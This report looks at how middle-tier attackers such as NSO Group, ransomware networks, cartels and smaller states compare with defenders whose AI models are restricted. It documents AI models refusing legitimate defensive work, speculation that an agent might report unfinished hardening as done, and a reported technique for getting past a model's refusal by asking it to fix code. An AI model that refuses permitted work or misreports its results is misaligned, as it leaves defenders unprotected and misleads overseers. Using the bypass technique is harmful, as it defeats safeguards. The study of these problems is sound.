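# Middle-tier adversaries: spyware vendors, criminal organizations and smaller states against restricted AI defenders

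## Who the middle-tier adversaries are and what a restricted defender is

Middle-tier adversaries are groups with far more money, skill and staying power than a lone hacker or a small terrorist cell, but less than a leading state. The most important are companies that sell spyware to governments, ransomware organizations (criminals who lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment), drug cartels, and smaller states such as North Korea. They have millions to hundreds of millions of dollars, and some have a state's protection.

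Suppose one of these groups wants to get into a finance ministry. The ministry's security team uses a commercial AI model to search its software for flaws, read its logs and take apart suspicious files. The company that makes the model restricts it. The model refuses some requests, only approved customers get its most capable version, and the company may be keeping a stronger model in-house because it doesn't yet trust that model. There are a few dozen attackers, they can spend a year on the job, and their own AI refuses nothing. Whether the ministry can keep them out depends a good deal on how capable a few dozen people with a year are, so it helps to have a scale of attacker capability.

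### RAND's five levels of operational capacity

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, built a scale that fits the question fairly well. In a study of how to stop thieves from copying advanced AI models, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts and sorted hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions and extends the work from AI models to research know-how.

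| Level and RAND's title | Comparable to the work of | Time | Budget for the one operation | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, little money but real access |
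| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

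RAND pairs these with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which aims to stop operations of the same number.

The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Head count also grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4, so the budget per person stays at about $100,000. The main change at OC4 is state support, which brings legal cover, access to communications networks, and colleagues who recruit informants or enter buildings. A rich criminal group can therefore outspend a typical OC4 operation and still lack that support.

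RAND rates operations, not actors. The titles of its levels name actors, but RAND calls them intuitive examples and says that the definitions override them. Its examples put the same actors at more than one level. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it carries out untargeted or low-priority attacks, and many famous criminal groups reach OC3 when they pick a target and work on it. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states. It is therefore more useful to ask what level of operation a gang would mount against a particular ministry, given what it stands to gain, than to ask what level the gang is.

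The definitions also describe capability by comparison. An OC3 operation is one roughly as capable as ten professionals working for several months, but it doesn't have to involve ten people. Four criminals whose AI does the work of the other six would be mounting an OC3 operation. RAND wrote the scale in 2024 and didn't account for this, so the dollar figures probably overstate what a given level of attack costs now, though no one knows by how much.

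### Where the four kinds of group fall

Much of an attacker's budget goes on zero-days and exploit chains. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know of or hasn't yet fixed, so even a victim who installs every update is exposed. An exploit chain is several flaws used one after another, for instance one to get into a phone's browser and others to get from the browser to the rest of the phone.

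To illustrate how people price attacks, RAND cites $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. At that price, a chain of three flaws would cost $1.5 million, which is over the OC3 budget. But RAND also warns against relying too heavily on such sums, because an attacker who has already built the tools can reuse them, and each further attack then costs much less than the first.

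2025 was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used that year, based on Google's own research and public reports. Google could tie 42 of them to a type of user. It attributed 18 to spyware vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, including ones based in China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. The remaining nine were used by financially motivated groups.

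That is decent evidence that the vendors' technical work belongs at OC4, but weaker evidence about who is strongest. More than half of the 90 have no known user, and the count omits any that went undetected. It also varies from year to year. Charrier and colleagues attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, which isn't enough to conclude that North Korea had lost its ability to use them.

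A vendor's customers make it even harder to classify. A government agency that buys finished spyware may have the staff of an OC3 operation, or fewer, but use tools that took OC4 effort to build. The agency also gives the vendor legal cover at home, which the vendor can't provide for itself. Together they look like an OC4 operation, even where neither would alone.

Ransomware organizations are the main example of OC3, and RAND names cybercrime syndicates in the category's title. They sometimes operate above that level. In two of the nine zero-day cases that Google linked to financial motives, the operation reportedly ended in ransomware. The criminal extortion group FIN11, or hackers linked to it, used zero-days in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025. These groups mostly lack the state backing associated with OC4, though the line between criminal and state groups is blurry. Google tracks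 one Russian group, UNC4895, that has run operations for both profit and espionage.

Drug cartels fit the scale worst. RAND's examples don't include them, so where to place them is a judgment. RAND assumes that each level can do everything the levels below it can. A cartel may well break that assumption, because it can have an intelligence agency's budget for bribes and threats but employ very few people who can write an exploit. The insider half of OC3 is the closest match, since a cartel that bribes or threatens a systems administrator gets an insider's access without hacking anything. The experts RAND consulted rated bribery and extortion as equally feasible at OC3 and OC4, so a cartel's shortage of hackers matters little when it uses those methods.

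Smaller states come closest to a plain OC4, where RAND places "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world". Money limits what they can do. RAND repeats an allegation that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, apparently per year. If that's right, a single OC5 operation at the full $1 billion would use up more than a year of its cyber spending. A small state could concentrate its effort that way once, for a target it wanted badly enough, but couldn't do so regularly.

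All four therefore span OC3 and OC4, each for its own reason. This complicates defense because the two levels call for different precautions. Preparing for ten skilled criminals doesn't prepare a security team for a bribed colleague or an attacker that can tap its phone lines.

### Three kinds of limit on the defender's AI

A defender is restricted when its AI refuses some tasks, when someone withholds the AI from it, or when developers keep the AI less capable for safety. These restrictions have different causes and remedies, though people often treat them as the same.

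Refusals come from guardrails, which can be behavior that the developer trains into the model or separate filters ("classifiers") that block material they rate as dangerous. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, puts such filters on Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that they block requests for exploits and for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak spots). When a filter blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

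Defenders need to talk about the same things as attackers, so AI models sometimes refuse to help them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 requests from an American college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The three AI models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening (closing off weak settings before an attacker finds them). They never refused requests to read logs.

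The models refused 21.8% of requests that included a claim of authority, such as "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too. Requests that combined a claim of authority with words like "exploit" or "payload" were refused 50% of the time, but this figure deserves some caution. The published rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained such words, so the 50% must come from a small number of conversations.

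The bigger reasons not to apply these figures to the present are that the models date from 2024 and that the researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals along with flat ones. Guardrails have also become more precise, at least according to their makers. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, though that ratio doesn't show how many legitimate requests still fail. Refusals probably still fall most heavily on the work that looks most like attacking, as they did in the study. Guardrails hindered real forensic work after an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

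A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues argue that an AI agent working alone often can't, and that it might leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done. They didn't test this, but the worry seems fair because more and more defensive work runs without a person watching each step.

Limits on access instead let the model do the task, but only for some people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has the strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Such programs, which give vetted defenders fewer guardrails or more capability than the public gets, are called trusted access.

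When Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, the next-best model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off for the test. A defender without access to Mythos would therefore keep most of the ability to find such flaws, but a single missed flaw can be enough for an attacker. The gap may also be wider for unpublished flaws, because published ones are likely to be easier to find. Anthropic also reports that an unnamed security firm checked the confirmed bugs that Mythos had found, and that every other leading model the firm tested had missed one in six of them.

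Access also comes in degrees. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a security product runs Mythos in the background and gives the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. The customer can't ask for the exploit. This restriction matters very little for routine patching, but it matters more for a team that is responding to an intrusion and has questions no product was designed to answer.

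Defenders can also lose access entirely. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, met a refusal, and then got it to reveal the flaws by asking it to fix the code. Three days after the order, about 100 security professionals published a letter demanding its reversal. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it. Several of the signatories run security companies, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their basic complaint is hard to dismiss, because the order took tools away from people who comply with the government. Both models were back by July 1. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security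 Guardrails*, reports that Fable returned with a stricter guardrail, a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

The remaining limit is that developers sometimes hold capability back because they can't yet verify that a stronger system is safe, whoever uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't quite meet the bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

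Vetting defenders doesn't help when a model is shelved because it might not behave safely. A hospital can prove that it is a hospital, which settles whether it would misuse the model but not how the model itself would behave. The remedy has to come from research into making and checking safe systems, which nobody can schedule. But attackers can't use a shelved model either, unless they steal it.

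These adversaries would steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its maker's controls, and running a model costs very little compared with training one. In 2024, RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, then one of the leading models, and less than half a cent for a model to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words).

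Most attackers don't need to steal a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models, run them privately and modify them. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, points out that people who run a model on their own machines don't have to share data with its developer. That helps a hospital protect patient records, but it also makes misuse harder for the developer to notice. Many open-weight models come with guardrails, but a user with modest skill can train them away. A model is unrestricted for a particular user if it never had safeguards, if someone has removed them, or if they don't bind that user.

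A defender can download the same model. Llama 3.3, the open-weight model that Campbell and colleagues tested, refused 6.6% of the students' requests, compared with 19.5% for the most cautious of the three models tested. So refusals alone needn't leave a defender helpless if it has the hardware, staff and management permission to run a second model, and if the open model is good enough for the job. Campbell and colleagues expect many organizations to stick with the safety-trained commercial product anyway.

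### What it means for a defense to hold

A defense can "hold" in three senses. It may stop the attacker from getting what it came for. It may fail at that but detect the attacker in time to limit the harm. Or it may miss the attack and still let the victim recover. A defender can meet one of these standards and fail the others, and the right standard depends on what the attacker wants.

For model weights, only prevention really counts, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. Spyware on a journalist's phone is similar. If it is found after a month, the attacker has already read that month's messages, although finding it may protect the next month's. But a company whose files a ransomware group has locked can be working again within days if it has clean backups, and many people would say that its defense held. If the group also copied the files and threatens to publish them, backups don't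 help with that threat. How much detection helps depends on how fast it is, and RAND notes that most of the stealthiest intruders, the kind that states employ, go undiscovered for years.

The break point is the level of attacker resources and skill above which a defense is no longer reliable. It depends on the defense and the standard applied to it, so the finance ministry has more than one. The ministry might prevent nearly all attacks up to OC2, detect most OC3 operations within a week, and rebuild its systems after almost any attack.

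Persistence matters as well as skill, and it separates the middle tier from a lone hacker. RAND's experts judged how likely a single operation is to succeed, and RAND adds that many attempts raise the overall odds. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 5% chance per attempt, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds about 64% of the time. So a defense that would very probably survive one OC3 operation may not survive a year of repeated attempts by a gang. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers and defenders both learn from failures, but repeated attempts still raise the odds.

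Estimates of the break point are also less certain toward the top of the scale. RAND's experts agreed much more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5, and middle-tier groups fall where that agreement starts to weaken. Many of the experts with national security backgrounds said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

To measure how much the restrictions matter, one has to compare the same defender with and without its AI's limits and see whether the break point moves. A ministry that leaves known flaws unpatched for months will fall to an OC2 attacker even if its AI has no limits. But if a ministry patches quickly and then can't get its AI to analyze a piece of malware during an intrusion, the limits have weakened its defense.

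## NSO Group and the market in phone exploits

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, spyware that lets a government read the messages and listen to the calls on someone's phone. Outsiders know more about its finances and methods than about those of most middle-tier adversaries, because Meta's WhatsApp sued it in 2019 and its executives had to testify.

### How a spyware vendor makes money

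A vendor looks for flaws in phones and popular apps, or buys them from other hackers. It combines several flaws into an exploit chain, attaches its spyware and licenses the result to governments, which choose whom to spy on. Once Apple or Google patches one of the flaws, the chain stops working on updated phones and the vendor needs a replacement. Customers pay for continued access, which the vendor can provide only by keeping skilled researchers at work.

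NSO's research team had 140 people and a $50 million budget, according to CTech's *Meta defeats NSO in spyware case, wins $168M over WhatsApp hack*. That is more people and five times the budget that RAND assumes for an OC4 operation. The comparison somewhat overstates NSO's capacity, because RAND's figures are for a single operation, while NSO's team served every customer and spent only part of its budget on phone flaws. Still, few criminal groups could afford a comparable team.

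Customers pay much less for NSO's spyware than it would cost them to build the equivalent. An NSO executive testified that European governments paid a "standard price" of $7 million between 2018 and 2020 to hack 15 devices at a time, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million*. Hacking phones outside the customer's country cost another $1 million or $2 million. The basic price is about $467,000 per device, and less if an agency switches targets during the license. The CIA and FBI together paid NSO $7.6 million. The New York Times had reported that the CIA paid for Djibouti's purchase and that the FBI bought the software to test it.

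Much of the price is for stealth. NSO's executives acknowledged that Pegasus's value depended on "zero-click" installation, which doesn't require the victim to open or tap anything. Swift (2025) reports in *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware* that NSO built its own copy of WhatsApp's software to learn how to deliver the spyware this way.

NSO's WhatsApp attacks brought in $61.7 million from spring 2018 to mid-2020. CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* takes this figure from a Meta document that drew partly on NSO's data, and puts the profit at between $21.3 million and $40.2 million, depending on how one counts research costs. It attributes all the revenue to a single flaw, but WhatsApp closed that flaw in May 2019, and $11.2 million of the revenue came in 2020. So the total probably includes revenue from later ways into WhatsApp, or payments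 under contracts that customers had already signed.

NSO was nevertheless short of money a few years later. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that it lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024 and had $5.1 million in the bank, according to CTech's *NSO seeks new trial after $168 million jury verdict in WhatsApp case*. Shohat was arguing that NSO couldn't pay damages, so he had reason to stress the losses, and according to other reporting the company was returning to roughly break-even under its then owner. But NSO had also restructured about $500 million in debt, and the US Commerce Department had put it on a trade blacklist in 2021.

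A vendor can therefore have an intelligence agency's skills without its guaranteed budget. If Apple breaks an exploit chain, a vendor may lose customers as well as the chain, while a state's hackers still get paid.

### WhatsApp's case against NSO

In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calling to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. An NSO document from the court case lists 1,223 of the targets, in 51 countries, with the most in Mexico (423), India (100) and Bahrain (82). About 100 of the victims were journalists and human rights activists.

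WhatsApp's engineers took 12 days to release a patch and lock NSO out of the company's servers, according to Meta's claim for damages in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. NSO replied that Meta had a patch out within 48 hours. Either response would be fast, and neither required attacking NSO. But NSO had been earning money from WhatsApp attacks since 2018, so WhatsApp may have stopped the attack within days of finding it but about a year after such attacks began. The 1,400 devices are also a fraction of the total. NSO's head of research testified that the company broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, and WhatsApp's lawyers said that up to tens of thousands were infected through WhatsApp, according to Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*.

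WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019. NSO argued that it was acting for foreign governments and should share their immunity from lawsuits. A district judge rejected this argument in 2020 and an appeals court rejected it in 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*. NSO's executives later admitted that the company kept using WhatsApp to install spyware after WhatsApp sued.

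Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken the main federal anti-hacking law, its Californian equivalent and WhatsApp's terms of service. The ruling left only damages for a jury to decide. Hamilton also sanctioned the company for withholding evidence.

NSO wanted to tell the jury that Pegasus helps governments catch terrorists and other serious criminals. Judge Hamilton didn't allow this argument, because NSO also maintained that it didn't know what its customers did with the software. It was inconsistent for NSO to take credit for arrests its customers made but deny responsibility when they spied on journalists. In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages.

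In October 2025, Hamilton cut the punitive award to about $4 million, nine times the compensation. That reduced the total NSO owed WhatsApp to $4,447,190, less than the company had charged one European government for a standard license. According to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, Hamilton wrote that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious".

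The same ruling contained a permanent injunction, which worried NSO far more. It bars the company from creating WhatsApp accounts and from making or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, and it orders NSO to destroy the code it already has. NSO told the court that such an order could put it out of business.

The injunction has large gaps, however. It doesn't bind NSO's customers or cover Meta's other products. NSO's executives had also told the court that Pegasus can get into phones through browsers and operating systems, according to The Record's *Jury orders NSO Group to pay $168 million to WhatsApp*. The injunction doesn't restrict other vendors either. When NSO asked Hamilton to suspend the order, it complained, among other things, that its competitors would face no such limits, according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future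 U.S. government work*. NSO had a point, since Shohat had testified in 2024 that he knew of competitors believed to have similar capabilities, as Courthouse News reports. Jim Lewis, a Washington cybersecurity expert, predicted after the verdict that NSO would probably disappear but that "the software will live on" under another name.

Days before the injunction, American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars, subject to approval from Israeli and US regulators, according to CTech's *Endgame for Pegasus?*. NSO confirmed the purchase and appointed a former US ambassador to Israel as executive chairman. It also began arguing that the injunction would stop the FBI from licensing Pegasus in the future.

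This didn't persuade Hamilton, who refused in December 2025 to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal but gave the company up to 45 days to ask the appeals court to step in, according to Smalley's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*. The appeal challenges the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) shows that it was still at the written-argument stage in mid-2026, so a higher court could still overturn much of what WhatsApp has won.

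In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. Its investigators had followed up user reports and found messages with links to malicious websites, which they attributed to NSO, as well as test accounts and groups. The campaign targeted fewer than ten people, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon, and Meta knew of no successful infections, according to Jungco (2026), in *Meta*.

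These attacks needed the victim to click a link, unlike the ones in 2019. If Meta is right that NSO sent the links, WhatsApp's defenses may have forced NSO to use a worse method. But WhatsApp could also have caught NSO's clumsier attempts and missed better ones, because users can report a suspicious link but not an attack they never see.

### The cost of proving an attack

Hamilton denied the contempt motion on October 16, 2026. WhatsApp's evidence that NSO was responsible came from a single witness, Andrew Blaich, an investigator on Meta's threat intelligence team. Blaich attributed 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO, citing registration patterns, device information and connections to servers NSO was known to control. WhatsApp withheld the details because it feared spyware companies would use them to avoid detection.

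The law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of contempt, and Hamilton found that WhatsApp hadn't provided it. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports Hamilton's view that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Hamilton did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

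Apple had already faced the same choice and dropped its lawsuit against NSO in September 2024, because continuing risked exposing "vital security information". Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, said that requiring such disclosures would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". According to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026), WhatsApp also argued that NSO deliberately hides its link to its operations by routing them through anonymizing infrastructure. As NSO gets better at hiding that link, WhatsApp has to reveal more to prove it.

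Hamilton's position is reasonable too. Investigators sometimes attribute attacks to the wrong group, and NSO can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. American courts can keep evidence from the public and show it only to the other side's outside lawyers, which would help. But those lawyers would probably need technical experts to challenge it, and each extra person who learns how WhatsApp detects NSO makes a leak more likely.

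Evidence from victims' phones may be easier to use. According to Security Affairs' *Meta Accuses NSO of Violating WhatsApp Court Injunction*, Greece used forensic evidence gathered by civil society groups to convict spyware executives in 2026, the first such criminal conviction anywhere. Vendors also learn something when this evidence is published, but it needn't reveal how a platform monitors its own servers.

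For now, WhatsApp can block NSO more easily than it can punish it. WhatsApp can delete an account on strong suspicion without having to explain the basis for it. This helps protect users in the short term but does little to discourage NSO from trying again, and its 140 researchers allow it to make many attempts.

### What phone hardening has achieved

Patching removes one flaw at a time, while hardening the phone makes whole classes of flaw harder to exploit, including flaws nobody has found. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) illustrates the work this makes for attackers. It describes an iPhone exploit kit containing 23 exploits, which together made five complete chains.

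| Stage of the attack | What the exploit does | Exploits in the kit |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw | Gives the attacker control of memory used by a web page | 5 |
| Pointer authentication bypass | Gets around a check that the phone's chip makes for tampered memory addresses | 5 |
| Sandbox escape | Breaks out of the confined space in which the iPhone runs web pages | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | Gains control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, or helps to | 6 |
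| Page protection bypass | Gets around a barrier that protects key memory even from a hijacked kernel | 5 |

Ten of the 23 exploits, those in the second and last rows, exist only because Apple added protections against attackers who had already found a flaw. Those protections made the kit considerably more work to build, but they didn't stop its builders. Some of the most advanced exploits used techniques that weren't public.

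The five browser exploits also show how a vendor replaces each exploit that Apple fixes. The first works on iPhone software versions 13 to 15.1.1, the second on 15.2 to 15.5, and so on without a gap to version 17.2.1, which Apple released in December 2023. The developers would have had over four years of unbroken access if each replacement was ready in time, but they may have written some of the exploits later to reach people with old phones.

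Apple also offers an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, which switches off features that attackers often use, such as most kinds of message attachment and some web technologies. Coruna checks for Lockdown Mode and quits if it is on. Google doesn't know whether Coruna's developers couldn't get past the setting or didn't want to risk detection by the kind of person who uses it. There is also some evidence that Lockdown Mode helps against NSO's spyware, Pegasus. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware, reported in 2023 that the setting had for a time warned users about one of Pegasus's zero-click attacks, and that the group had seen no case in which the attack succeeded with the setting on.

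Lockdown Mode only helps people who turn it on before they are attacked. A journalist who covers corruption may well do so, but the journalist's sister probably won't, even though her phone also holds their conversations.

Apple's newer protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, doesn't depend on the user. Apple introduced it with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Many exploits make a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Memory Integrity Enforcement gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and the chip checks that a program presents the right one. If the tags don't match, the phone stops the program. Apple reported that its engineers tried to rebuild past exploit chains to get around the protection and couldn't make any of them work.

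That result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that designed the protection, and spyware vendors have more time and more reason to keep trying. The best-known attacks since then don't test the protection. Coruna is too old, and a second iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword, works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, while the iPhone 17 has only run later versions. Most people also won't own a phone with the new chip for years.

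### How exploits reach weaker groups

Exploit brokers buy flaws from the people who find them and resell them. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, advertised $5 million to $7 million for an exploit chain that takes over an iPhone without the user clicking anything. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero had offered up to $20 million for a chain against iPhones or Android phones. These are advertised maximums, and nobody outside the trade knows how often brokers pay them. At Crowdfense's advertised prices, NSO's whole research budget would buy seven to ten iPhone chains, and a single new chain would cost five to seven times the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 category.

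Stolen exploits can be much cheaper. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, the part of the American defense contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, including at least eight exploit components, and selling them to a Russian broker over about three years. The US Treasury later identified the broker as Operation Zero. Williams received about $1.3 million, while prosecutors put the contractor's loss at $35 million.

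The broker paid less than 4% of what the theft cost L3Harris. It got components rather than finished exploit chains, and would have had to spend more to make them useful. Even so, it paid close to an OC3 budget for work that only an OC4 organization could have produced. Apple's hardening does not help with this problem, because the seller was authorized to enter the building where the exploits were kept.

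Exploits also pass down to weaker groups after others have used them, and the clearest case is Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit. In February 2025, Google captured parts of it in an attack by a customer of a surveillance vendor. That summer, a group that Google suspects of spying for Russia hid the kit in compromised Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone. SecurityWeek reports that iVerify, a mobile security company, considers this the first publicly observed mass attack on iPhones.

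The criminals wanted money, so they attached software that searched for bank details and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets, with modules for 18 specific apps. The case is a good example of why RAND rates operations and not actors, because a gang that probably could never have written these exploits was running five complete chains of them.

By then, though, the chains were old. Apple had fixed the last of the five browser flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use, and anyone who had installed that update was safe from Coruna in all three campaigns. The patches probably also made the kit much cheaper to acquire. A vendor can't use a patched chain against a minister who keeps their phone updated, but a criminal who will steal from anyone can still use it against the many people who never update.

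Google doesn't know how Coruna changed hands, though it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. Its dates are also only for when it noticed each group, so the criminals may have had the kit for longer. In another case, in 2024, Google caught Russian state hackers reusing exploits from NSO and another vendor, Intellexa, according to a news report. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) cites that report as evidence that NSO threatens US national security.

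DarkSword spread faster, and while it was newer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance vendors and suspected state hackers have used it since at least November 2025. It combines six flaws, some of them zero-days, and its users have attacked people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026). The groups used it to install three different families of spyware, which suggests that they had bought or copied the same exploit and then added their own tools.

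In Google's latest count of zero-days, Charrier and colleagues attributed only nine to financially motivated groups, half as many as to spyware vendors. The count probably understates the danger that weaker groups pose to ordinary phone users, because it leaves out criminals who reuse a vendor's old exploits after a patch is released.

Which attackers can break into a phone depends heavily on how quickly its owner installs updates. Phone makers write the same patches for everyone, but an old phone running old software may be exposed to a criminal gang with a second-hand exploit kit, while the main threat to a new, updated phone is a government that can pay for a working zero-day chain.

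### Whether vendors use AI to find flaws

There is very little public evidence that spyware vendors use AI to find flaws. The closest evidence in Google's analysis of Coruna is that some messages in the code contain emojis and read as if a language model had written them. But they are in Chinese and belong to the software that steals from wallets, which the criminals seem to have added. The exploits have detailed notes in native English and target software from 2023 and earlier, when AI was far worse at this kind of work.

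The lack of evidence that spyware vendors use AI to find flaws doesn't mean much, because a finished exploit doesn't usually show how someone found the flaw, and vendors have no reason to disclose it. AI would be useful to them, since finding flaws is most of what their researchers do. They can also afford the computers to run an open-weight model privately, with its guardrails removed. It would be surprising if none of them were doing so by now.

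Phone makers have advantages in that race. They have all the source code, while an outsider often has to work backward from the finished software. Apple can also break a chain by finding and fixing any one of its flaws. If AI helps both sides find flaws at the same rate, the vendors' stock of secret flaws should shrink as phone makers find the same ones. That is part of the case for giving defenders the stronger model first, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to do. But a vendor needs only one working chain at a time, and it benefits because people are slow to install patches.

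Guardrails are also a smaller problem for phone makers than for most defenders. Google builds its own AI models and can decide what they refuse. Apple and Meta are big enough to get trusted access to other companies' models, or to run their own. Much of their work is finding and fixing flaws in their own code, which they can do without writing a complete attack.

The people who examine victims' phones are in a weaker position. They often work in small nonprofit teams, and phone makers rely on them. Apple issued a security update for more than a billion devices because of a zero-day that Citizen Lab discovered. These teams take malware apart, and the 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused about a third of legitimate requests for help with that work. If current models still refuse often, a team like Citizen Lab will take longer to work out what is on a phone, and Apple will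 hear about the flaw later.

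## Ransomware organizations

Ransomware organizations can attack whichever companies are easiest to break into, whereas a spyware vendor has to break into the phone its customer names, however well Apple protects it. Ransomware organizations can therefore make good money without new exploits. Many of them lock a victim's files, threaten to publish copies, and demand payment in cryptocurrency.

### How the business is organized

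Specialists divide the work of a ransomware attack. Developers write the software that encrypts files and run a "leak site", where the group names its victims and publishes stolen data. Affiliates carry out the attacks and split each ransom with the developers. Access brokers break into companies and sell that access. Negotiators bargain with victims, and launderers turn the cryptocurrency from ransoms into money the group can spend.

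Conti, a Russian-speaking group, did much of this in-house. In early 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked its internal chats, which showed managers, specialist teams and staff on regular salaries. Conti dropped its name within months, but some of its people kept working. In November 2026 Ukrainian police arrested four suspected key members of an extortion group of at least 27 people. *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the authorities linked the group to a wider network of more than 60 people, including former Conti members. The hackers had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies, or about $1.4 million per company on average.

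On RAND's scale, that network had more people than an OC3 operation and took in more money than an OC4 operation's budget, though that income came from many attacks. It lacked the state backing that RAND associates with OC4, at least in Ukraine, where police carried out 66 searches.

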